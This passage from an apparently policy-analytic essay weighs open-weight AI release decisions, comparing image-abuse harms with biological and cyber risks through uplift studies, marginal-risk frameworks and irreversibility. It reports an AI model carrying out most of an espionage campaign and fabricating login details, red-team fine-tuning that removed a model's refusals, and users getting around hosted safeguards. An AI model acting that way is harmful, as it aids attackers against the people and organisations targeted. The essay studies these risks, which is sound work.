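That leaves about 400,000 AI-related reports for 2025, or roughly 2% of all 21.3 million reports in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*. More than 145,000 involved people using AI tools on existing CSAM files without a text prompt, over 30,000 involved attempts to generate new material from an uploaded file, and over 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. Another 133,000 contained too little information to show how anyone had used AI.

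The earlier rise from 4,700 to 67,000 may have similar problems. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If the division ticked the box on all of them, its reports made up 46% of that year's total. NCMEC also added an option to its form in October 2023 to flag individual files as AI-generated, so companies had this option for only the last few months of the baseline year.

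But companies also miss a lot. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports, while the companies that sent the reports had flagged only about 11,000. NCMEC also counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025. The harm is certainly real, but the CyberTipline totals don't measure how fast it is growing.

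### Uplift studies in biology

The closest thing to direct evidence about biological attacks is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Researchers usually assign volunteers at random to use either a model or just the internet. They can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they use a safer task that requires some of the same knowledge or skill.

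Three studies used very different tasks. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports a trial in which people wrote plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), beginners worked on problems at a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), 153 beginners worked in a laboratory.

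| Study | Task | Result with the internet only | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, in up to two days | Average score of 25% | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity | Baseline | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete a series of harmless laboratory tasks related to virology | 5 of 76 people finished | 4 of 77 people finished |

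The measured benefit was large on written tasks, but there was none in the laboratory, at least by the trial's main measure. This fits the view that a chatbot can't easily make up for a lack of practical skill. A person can have a correct protocol and still contaminate the sample. However, the studies also used different models and scoring, which may explain part of the difference.

The laboratory result is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because so few people finished. If a model doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would miss the effect about 70% of the time. On one task, growing cells, 69% of the people with a model succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a gap that chance could just about explain. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible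 range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

The volunteers in both academic studies were beginners. A trained biologist with bad intentions needs less help from a model, but is also better able to use its advice. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so it's poor evidence about what a much stronger model would do.

### Capability evaluations

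A capability evaluation tests the model without human volunteers. It is cheaper than an uplift study, and a developer can repeat it for every new model. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's April 2025 model, o3, scored 43.8%.

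Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to beginners in the laboratory that summer, although the preceding result alone might have suggested that models of that generation would help them a great deal. Part of the reason may be that people don't use models as effectively as they could. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. A good score therefore shows that knowledge is available, but not that a particular person could use it. The finding also suggests that uplift could rise without any new knowledge in the models, if they became better at detecting users' mistakes.

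Some tests measure whether a model will help rather than whether it can. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five models failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. This is evidence of weak safeguards, but showing danger would also require evidence that the answers were correct and hard to get elsewhere.

Evaluations like these are much better evidence for image abuse than for biological attacks. When a tool in the AI Forensics test undresses a woman in a photograph, it has already produced the abusive image. An attacker would still need materials, skill, time and luck after a model answers a question about virology, and the answer doesn't show whether anyone has them.

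### Forecasts and scenarios

Experts can try to estimate those missing steps. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

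Taken literally, the difference of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. But most of the experts expected the capability to arrive after 2030, and further testing suggested that o3 had already reached it in 2025. An expert who is wrong about the speed of AI progress may still be right about epidemics, but the epidemic forecast can't be checked in the same way.

Other researchers avoid precise numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers how wars that don't directly involve the great powers might affect terrorism. It divides expected harm into how often groups attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how severe the attacks are. The paper concludes that more such wars would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, partly because AI could help groups plan. It reports moderate confidence in the effect of AI-assisted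 planning and low confidence in the effect of AI-enabled coordination. The overall effect could be lower than the paper estimates or much higher, particularly for biological attacks. Words like "probable" avoid false precision, but a developer can't easily weigh them against a count such as 24,105 images.

Forecasters can also leave out dangers they haven't thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience "the Lucretius problem". They propose that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios to identify more events that might need a probability. This seems a sensible way to avoid gaps, but adding detail makes a scenario more convincing while making it less likely, since each detail is one more thing that has to happen.

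The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) takes a related approach. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what led to it. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and their co-authors ask how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that uses AI. They sketch two hypothetical scenarios and make nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur.

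Because the predictions are falsifiable, readers can check whether an attack happened as predicted, which they couldn't do with a vague warning. But the main test of a prediction about how the first attack will occur is the attack itself. A developer deciding on a release this year can use the predictions to look for weak points in its own plans, but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

### Attacks already on record

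AI-assisted cyberattacks have already happened. In *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state used Claude, Anthropic's own model, against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. Claude also made things up, including login details that didn't work.

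The case Anthropic reported was espionage rather than a catastrophe, and Anthropic was describing misuse of its own product. Still, the report documents real attackers using a model against real targets, and there is no comparable evidence for biology. Anthropic could write the report because it hosted Claude and had records of what the attackers did. The developer of an open-weight model would not have those records. Public reports of cyber misuse therefore probably overrepresent hosted models, and they can't show which form of release attackers use more.

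Terrorist groups have also started using AI. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. The ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with the arrest of a Montreal teenager who police allege used AI while possibly planning a school attack. Both cases concern violence far smaller in scale than a pandemic.

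Analysts disagree about whether they are early signs of something worse. The CTC at West Point's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical and are based more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. It adds that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and reliable technologies. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

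The historical pattern is good evidence about what most groups will do. Because chatbots are cheap and accessible, it also suggests that terrorists will keep adopting them. It is less reassuring about the rare groups that want unusual weapons, and one such group might be enough to cause a catastrophe. An example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

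### From evidence to a release decision

For everyday harm, researchers can count events but struggle to trace them to a model. Stability AI, for example, could not learn from surveys and download counts how many people its image generators had harmed, because the surveys don't identify the models used and the download counts don't measure victims. The 4chan study comes closest to connecting the two kinds of data, but it covers one board and relies on a detector. Even perfect tracing would show only which model people used, not whether they would have used another if that one had been unavailable.

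For catastrophic risk, researchers can measure what a model does, but they have to infer how often catastrophes would result. Suppose an uplift study shows that a model doubles the chance that an attempted biological attack succeeds. If ten groups make an attempt each decade, and each would have a 1% chance of success without the model, the model raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 to 0.2 a decade. If only one group tries, the increase is from 0.01 to 0.02. Researchers can get the doubling from the study, but they have to estimate the number of groups and their chance of success from intelligence work, history or guesswork. The model might also lead more groups to try, which a trial with volunteers would not show.

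Errors in the evidence on everyday harm are easier to correct. Amazon's scans inflated the CyberTipline total several times over, but reporters and Amazon's reviewers could discover this by checking the files. No one can check whether 1.5% was the right probability for an epidemic. In that sense the evidence on everyday harm is much stronger, even though individual headlines about it have been badly wrong.

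This difference in the quality of the evidence doesn't show which harm is greater, but it does affect what a developer should do to learn more. For image abuse, a few inexpensive steps would help, such as asking the same survey questions every year or splitting the "Generative AI" box into several. For biological attacks, larger trials would improve one part of the estimate but leave others almost as uncertain.

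### Waiting for observed harm

Those who would limit release only after harm has occurred argue that keeping a model's weights private immediately deprives researchers, hospitals and small companies of access to them, while predicted misuse may never happen. If it does, they argue, governments can respond then and will know what they are responding to.

High scores on a virology test did not translate into clear success in the laboratory. Amazon's million reports to the CyberTipline came from scanning training data, so a law limiting image generators would have done nothing about them. This suggests that even people acting on apparently observed harm can get the problem wrong.

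But image abuse has already been observed. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the pattern back to December 2017, almost five years before the release of Stable Diffusion, when Reddit users put women celebrities' faces into nude photographs. A belief in waiting for observed harm is therefore no reason to oppose limits on image generators that make such abuse easy.

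It seems more reasonable to let evidence about one model count against the next, when both can do the same thing and people can modify them in the same way, than to treat each new model as a separate case. Waiting for new evidence each time would make the rule far too slow. By the end of 2024, a few months after Flux's release, people had downloaded deepfake versions of it from Civitai more than 700,000 times. The same thing then happened with video. Developers had years of evidence about image generators before Wan came out, and waiting for harm from video generators as well meant waiting for more victims.

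Observing a harm doesn't guarantee a good response. Ding and colleagues describe the response so far as a game of whack-a-mole, in which one image, model or app disappears and another soon takes its place. The argument for waiting assumes that evidence will lead to effective action, but eight years of experience with intimate deepfakes give only limited support for that assumption.

The first observed harm from a catastrophic risk could be the catastrophe itself. Waiting for evidence makes more sense if smaller incidents are likely to come first. This is fairly plausible for cyberattacks, since attackers already use AI in campaigns that do limited damage, and defenders can learn from them. It's less clear for biology, where a failed attempt might give warning but a successful release of a contagious virus might not stay small. Even a decade without such an event would provide little reassurance,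 because these events are rare.

Even a clear warning might not prompt governments to act. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines which early disasters would lead to prevention, and gives COVID-19 as a discouraging example. The pandemic caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments still haven't adopted many available protections, such as equipment stockpiles and cleaner indoor air. But this is only one case, and governments might respond more strongly to a deliberate attack, which would give them someone to blame.

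People who argue for waiting are most persuasive when they ask for evidence, and a developer can gather evidence without waiting for deaths. It could decide in advance to withhold a model's weights if a laboratory trial shows that the model doubles beginners' success. But it is hard to run a trial that is big enough and fast enough. With completion rates as low as those in the 2025 trial, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, over four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. They would also have to finish before the model was out of date. Until such trials are practical, a developer will have to decide in advance what to do if the result is unclear. Releasing a model after an unclear result is much riskier for a virology model than for an image generator.

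## How much harm a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. For example, a trial might show that a text model doubles beginners' success in a laboratory, but releasing that model might change little if they could get the same help from one that is already public. Marginal risk is the main proposal for judging everyday harms and catastrophic risks by one test, since it makes sense to compare both with what is already possible.

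Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step framework in February 2024, borrowing from how computer security experts model threats. The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, used marginal risks and benefits as the basis for its report on open-weight models that year. Organisations as different as Meta, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology had urged it to do so.

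### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps to image abuse. For biology, they only reviewed a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, but the gaps they found in it show what a full analysis would need.

An analyst starts by describing the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. For image abuse, the attackers are mostly individuals or online groups who make sexual images of people they know or of public figures. Gopal and colleagues worried about untrained people who obtain and create a virus capable of causing a pandemic. A team of trained virologists would need a separate analysis.

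The second step is to estimate the risk that would exist without open-weight models. People were making fake nude images with Photoshop long before Stable Diffusion, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. For biology, the analyst would need to know how likely a lone attacker is to succeed using only books and the internet. Gopal and colleagues gave no estimate of this. The forecasters' figure of 0.3% a year for a large human-caused epidemic is one attempt at a baseline.

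Third, the analyst lists existing defences. The nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms, though it can't reach every private chat. Defences against a biological attack include controls on raw materials and DNA synthesis machines, immunity from earlier diseases, and the small number of people who can assemble a virus.

In the fourth step, the analyst asks what harm open-weight models add. People could fine-tune an image generator to depict a particular person, and others could then use it without Photoshop skills. Users could also remove the guardrails that a host would enforce. There were already documented victims. For biology, Kapoor and colleagues pointed to two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. They also warned against assuming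 that a hosted model is a safe baseline, because users can sometimes get around its safeguards.

The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Many image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop them spreading, but feasible to crack down on models tailored for abuse. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, an earlier summary by some of the same researchers, gives Civitai as an example of where to intervene, since it let users offer bounties for models that made pornography of real people. In biology, the better defences may also be downstream of the model, such as stricter checks on what people can buy. Gopal and colleagues proposed legal liability and insurance instead, but gave no evidence that either would stop a well-resourced attacker.

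Finally, the analyst states the assumptions. The image analysis assumes that people will keep misusing models already in circulation, however safe future ones are. A biological analysis needs assumptions about how fast models will improve and whether fine-tuning could make a model useful for creating new pathogens.

### What the test found in 2024, and since

Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six incomplete. The table shows the scores for three of them: Lakatos's study of NCII, Gopal and colleagues' biology paper, and Thiel and colleagues' study of CSAM.

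| Step | NCII | Biology | CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Full | Full | Full |
| Existing risk | Partial | Absent | Full |
| Existing defences | Absent | Partial | Full |
| Added risk | Partial | Absent | Full |
| Ease of defence | Partial | Absent | Full |
| Assumptions | Absent | Absent | Full |

The biology paper's analysis was incomplete because it never compared a model with a search engine. The paper may have been right about the danger, but it couldn't show that the model increased it. The CSAM study shows that a full analysis is possible while a problem is still small. In 2023, less than 1% of the material on forums for sharing CSAM was photorealistic and computer-generated, and most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models.

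Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models posed considerable marginal risk for NCII. Their co-author Rishi Bommasani went further in an October 2024 interview with Tech Brew, *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*, saying that CSAM and NCII "stand alone for the most part" in having comprehensive evidence of marginal risk. He said he had seen nothing that materially strengthened the case for marginal risk in biology.

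Evidence since then has mostly strengthened the finding on image abuse, as people have adapted newer models such as Flux and Wan in the same way. The finding on biology has changed more, because after Anthropic's trial of written attack plans it's no longer safe to say that models add little to a web search. The laboratory trial didn't settle how much models add to the risk of an actual attack. Anthropic also tested its own hosted model against internet access alone, so its trial didn't measure what open weights would add when people already have hosted AI.

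Findings of low marginal risk can go out of date, and the 2024 finding on cybersecurity has held up least well. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, and knew of no evidence that attackers had used open-weight models for this successfully. Two and a half years later, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's ability to find such flaws.

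OpenAI applied the test before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers acted as an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. Then they trained it on biology problems, with access to a web browser.

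OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) separates absolute risk from marginal risk. The absolute risk is that an attacker could fine-tune the model until it gave beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that it did not reach that level. The marginal risk is that the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the maliciously fine-tuned version. On a set of outside tests, that version beat DeepSeek's R1-0528 by about three to five points.

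Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and this conclusion contributed to the decision to release the model. They hadn't given the competing models the same malicious training, so their comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. Their analysis is much better than any that existed for biology in early 2024, though it measures capability on tests rather than the chance of an attack.

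### If similar models already exist

By mid-2025 the leading models had similar capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on one assessment of practical biological knowledge, and that other leading open-weight models did about as well. When models are this similar, nearly every new one can pass a test of marginal risk, because it adds little to the risk from models already available.

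Kamachee and colleagues argue that one developer's restraint with its next video generator can still matter, even though Wan and Stable Video Diffusion are already on people's computers. They call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Small obstacles help, they say, because many perpetrators of image abuse are minors with little technical skill. A teenager who would use an app on impulse may not spend a weekend learning to install a model. They add that early releases set habits. Developers trained image generators on the LAION dataset for over two years before its maintainers released a version cleaned of known CSAM in August 2024, and people still use those generators.

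Their main analogy is digital piracy. They cite Smith (2023), who concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find the material.

The piracy analogy supports the general point about friction, but the 14% figure can't be applied to image abuse. Suppose a film has 1,000 legal sales and 1,000 pirated copies a week. A 14% rise in sales means about 140 people who would have pirated the film bought it. It doesn't show how many of the other 860 gave up. With image abuse, giving up is the result that matters, and there is no legal version of a fake nude of a classmate to buy instead. A pirate also has to search again for every film, whereas someone who has installed a working model can keep using it.

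Search engines also play a different role from model developers. They removed links to material that remained online, which is closer to Civitai removing deepfake models, or an app store removing nudify apps, than to a developer withholding one more set of weights.

Stable Diffusion's own history is better evidence, though it is mixed. Stability AI filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues found only 186 explicit variants of the version 2 models on Civitai, compared with 37,075 for the version 1 models. But version 1 was still available, and people who wanted explicit images could keep using it. The filter kept the new model from adding much, but probably did little to reduce the total. The company then appears to have gone back to training on sexual content for SDXL, released in July 2023. Users made at least 19,015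 explicit variants of SDXL, so they evidently found it worth switching to even though they could still use the older model.

The Grok episode is harder to reconcile with the argument. Open-weight image generators and nudify apps had been around for years by the end of 2025, yet Grok's users still made thousands of sexualised images, which suggests that existing tools hadn't met the demand. Some of those users would have used another tool, but it's hard to believe that most would have. A comparison of test scores would miss Grok's effect because it added convenience and reach rather than a new capability.

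*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which a second dangerous model would add no misuse risk. Attackers must know about the first model and be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain nothing from using the two together. Image abuse clearly doesn't meet the switching condition, at least for unskilled users. A group planning a biological attack has more reason to look for the best model and put up with inconvenience, so the difficulty of switching is probably a weaker defence there. But the group might still rely on a famous model because it doesn't know that an obscure one is better, or it might combine two models with different strengths.

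So the argument that a release adds little harm because equivalent models are already available is stronger for biology than for image abuse, provided the models are in fact equivalent. Developers can check this fairly well for open-weight models by downloading and testing them, as OpenAI did. Williams and colleagues point out that checking is much harder for a competitor's hosted model, whose safeguards may be partly secret.

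A developer may still have done wrong even when its release adds no harm. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in five companies' asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each company could say that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure in its mine. Some courts would hold all five liable anyway, and Williams and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could apply when several models contribute to NCII of one person. NTIA likewise says that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

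### The moving baseline

A marginal test makes Vredenburgh's problem of small risks adding up harder to spot, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns about successive open-weight releases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls the effect "risk creep".

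Suppose a rule permits any release that raises the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack by no more than 10% of its current level. If the chance starts at 0.01% and every release uses the full allowance, the chance after *n* releases is 0.01% × 1.1ⁿ.

| Releases so far | Yearly chance | Rise since the last release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.0195% | 10% | 95% |
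| 8 | 0.0214% | 10% | 114% |
| 24 | 0.0985% | 10% | 885% |

Six developers releasing four models each could raise the chance almost tenfold in a year without anyone breaking the rule. If the rule instead capped the chance at twice its starting level, the eighth release would fail. If image abuse grew by the same factor, from 100,000 victims a year to about 985,000, the increase would at least be likely to show up in surveys.

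A developer can also exploit a moving baseline. A model that raised the chance by 21% would fail the test, but the developer could pass by releasing a weaker version first and the full version later, each adding 10%. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes this objection and argues that marginal risk gives companies an excuse for dangerous behaviour. It compares them to a laboratory that excuses its poor security because another laboratory is just as careless.

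The example assumes that every release adds something new, which often won't be true. If ten models give the same help and an attacker needs only one, the tenth adds almost no risk. One reader of the post illustrated this with an invented case in which two reckless developers create an 86.4% chance of disaster and a third raises it only to 89.28%. The post's author accepted the correction. The objection is therefore strongest against a series of steadily improving models, which is roughly what developers have been releasing.

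The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline, such as the technology available in 2023. Anthropic has used one for its initial assessments, before it considers safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a careful company could fall behind competitors that ignore the baseline, and that the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline would also block a later model that adds no risk if other developers had already added all the risk the policy allows.

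*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. It recommends that they state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current norm and share enough information for others to compare them. That would discourage a company from falling below its competitors, but it wouldn't stop all of them from gradually lowering their standards together.

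It seems best to report both figures. The comparison with existing models estimates how much harm one release would add, while the comparison with a fixed date shows whether total harm has grown too large. No single developer can control the total, so limiting it would require a government or a binding agreement between companies.

### Whether one test makes one policy

The six questions apply to both the image generator and the text model in the opening example, and they don't automatically put catastrophic risks first. In early 2024, a developer answering them would have had more reason to restrict the image generator, because its added harm was already visible.

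A shortcut for deciding which models to test can miss models that cause everyday harms. NTIA's analysis covered models with at least 10 billion parameters, and its second condition for a "marginal" risk was that smaller models and other technologies did not pose it equally. Yet NTIA notes that people make CSAM and NCII with open-weight models well below that size. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models far behind the best closed ones. That makes sense for biology, where the most capable models are the main concern, but a less capable image generator that runs on a laptop can still do a great deal of harm.

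The measurements also have to differ. For the text model, the developer needs tests that compare the model with experts and trials that compare it with the internet. For the image generator, the developer needs to know how easily an unskilled person could use the model on a photograph of someone they know, and how many people would have access to it.

Using the same test for both kinds of harm, with different inputs, creates one policy only in the sense of a shared procedure. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework isn't a complete method for deciding on releases, because it has no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of openness. It also doesn't set a common threshold for how much added risk is acceptable. A developer could learn that releasing one model would lead to 500 more victims of image abuse a year and that releasing another would raise the chance of an attack by 0.001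 percentage points. The developer would still have to decide how much of each to accept.

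## What can be undone after a release

A developer that finds it has accepted too much harm may want to reverse its decision. Özcan and colleagues argue for caution with advanced open-weight models partly because they come with "no undo button". The same is true of a small open-weight image generator. "Irreversible" can describe the release of the weights, the spread of a capability to other people and models, the injury to a victim, or the damage to a society, and these four differ in whether they can be undone.

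### Weights and capabilities

A developer can easily withdraw access to a hosted model, but not to a model whose weights are public. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world.

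That is true of both image models and models that answer questions about viruses. Fewer people may keep a copy of a very large text model, but any of them can repost it.

Recovering every copy of the original model wouldn't be enough either, because a capability spreads beyond the model that introduced it. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) counted 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for uses that download sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. The largest group, 7,917 models, builds on Illustrious, which is derived from Stability AI's SDXL but would still work if every copy of SDXL were deleted.

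People also pass on what they have learned. Cui and colleagues found links on the 4chan board to two guides, one for images and one for video, that take a reader with no machine-learning experience from installing the software to a finished result. The video guide is a general tutorial for Wan, and much of it explains how to cut the time to make a clip from 50 minutes to 5 on consumer hardware. Users of a text model could likewise keep a laboratory method they had learned from it, or write a guide to removing its refusals.

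Weights and capabilities are about equally hard to take back for everyday and catastrophic harms. But a partial withdrawal helps more against image abuse than against catastrophic misuse, because inconvenience deters more of the people involved in image abuse.

### The LAION-5B dataset

In March 2022 the nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, an index of links to about 5.8 billion captioned images, which users had to download from the web themselves. Stability AI funded the dataset and trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on it. According to 404 Media, public chats show that LAION's leaders knew child sexual abuse material (CSAM) might end up in their datasets.

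Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, compared hashes (digital fingerprints) of the images with those of known abuse images, which let researchers find matches without looking at the pictures. They also used classifiers to pick out new candidates, which outside organisations checked. The search found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely CSAM, about one in every 5.8 million.

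LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it, but had no way to make them do so. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop people sharing it, when no central authority hosts the data.

A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) says it checked the links against more than 16 million hashes from child-protection groups and removed 2,236 matches, more than half of which it thinks no longer worked. When a corrected dataset is published, someone with the old version could compare the two to get a list of links to abuse images. But Re-LAION-5B also omits tens of millions of other links, which hide the illegal ones, so people with old copies can safely use the comparison to clean them.

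LAION could therefore repair its dataset for anyone willing to update, but not the models already trained on it, because changing a dataset doesn't change existing weights. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report had recommended that such models "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". Yet Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it the week the cleaned dataset came out. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. By then the model had been public for almost two years. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues still found 4,812 models for restricted uses built on Stable Diffusion 1 or 2.

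It is less clear how much harm the abuse images did by being in the training data. The Stanford group thought the images probably influenced what the tools could produce and, as Fortune (2023) reported, reinforced the earlier abuse of victims who appeared in the data repeatedly. But a model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two. Retraining without the 1,008 images would have stopped developers using those victims' pictures, but probably would have removed only a small part of the model's ability to make new CSAM.

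### The models Civitai deleted

Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people tested whether a platform could undo the spread of finished models. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

Civitai had hinted at changes before the announcement, and users had already started organising. It then gave uploaders a short period before deleting their models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that hundreds of people on the chat service Discord used that time to download the models and re-upload them to Hugging Face, some of them with a program that transferred files in batches. The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. A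 separate website matched each deleted model to its new location.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and a reporter found over 5,000 of them, or up to a tenth, on Hugging Face. The total still in circulation must be higher, since people could have kept private copies or posted them elsewhere, but the ban may have made a large share of the models harder to get. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) concludes that harmful models can "migrate rather than disappear". The reporter, who used a list of deleted models related to that paper, confirmed that some had migrated, but nobody has shown that most of them did.

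Hugging Face also hosted much of what survived, and could have removed it. In July 2025 the news site Transformer sent the company the addresses of models that broke its rules, including one made to produce sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company took down some of the models but left others, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most. Wang and colleagues later traced 3,820 archived files on Hugging Face to 424 accounts. Closing those accounts would have made the public copies much harder to find, although private copies would have remained. The Civitai case is therefore evidence of poor coordination between platforms as well as of irreversibility.

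Two 2026 studies measured how often models remain available after the site that first hosted them bans them. The figure was 12% in Wang and colleagues' sample and 63% in Cui and colleagues' sample of explicit models that 4chan users shared through one archive. The second figure is probably higher because the archive exists to preserve deleted models, and because the first sample includes many models that sites have less reason to remove, such as those that copy cartoon characters.

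### What a victim can get back

Image abuse is reversible only if someone can delete the image, as takedown laws now require some platforms to do. The LAION search offers a rough test of how well deletion works. Child-protection groups had already catalogued many of the abuse images Thiel found so that compancould recognise and remove them. Of the 2,236 matched links, about 1,230 had probably stopped working, but about 1,010 still led to an image in December 2023. Removing half the copies does not restore a victim's privacy, because anyone can make more from a single remaining copy.

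A hash can identify copies of a known image, but a person with a photograph of the victim and a suitable AI model can make a new image with a different hash. Some services charge as little as $0.06 per image. With an adapter trained on the victim's face, the person doesn't even need a photograph. Cui and colleagues found 864 explicit adapters made to depict particular people, nearly all of them female celebrities. Deleting every existing image of one of these women would not stop people from using the adapter to make more.

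However, deleting a 4chan thread might remove the only public copy of an image of someone who wasn't a celebrity, since these images tended to stay in one thread. But users of the board also exchanged images through file-hosting sites and invited one another to private groups on Discord and Telegram, and a victim can't check whether strangers have saved copies on their computers.

That uncertainty is part of the harm. For a 2021 study, the legal scholar Clare McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Many described the harm as constant, because the images could resurface at any time and anyone they met might have seen them. The interviews predate Stable Diffusion, so they are indirect evidence about AI-made images, but people can fear that an image will reappear whether it is real or fake.

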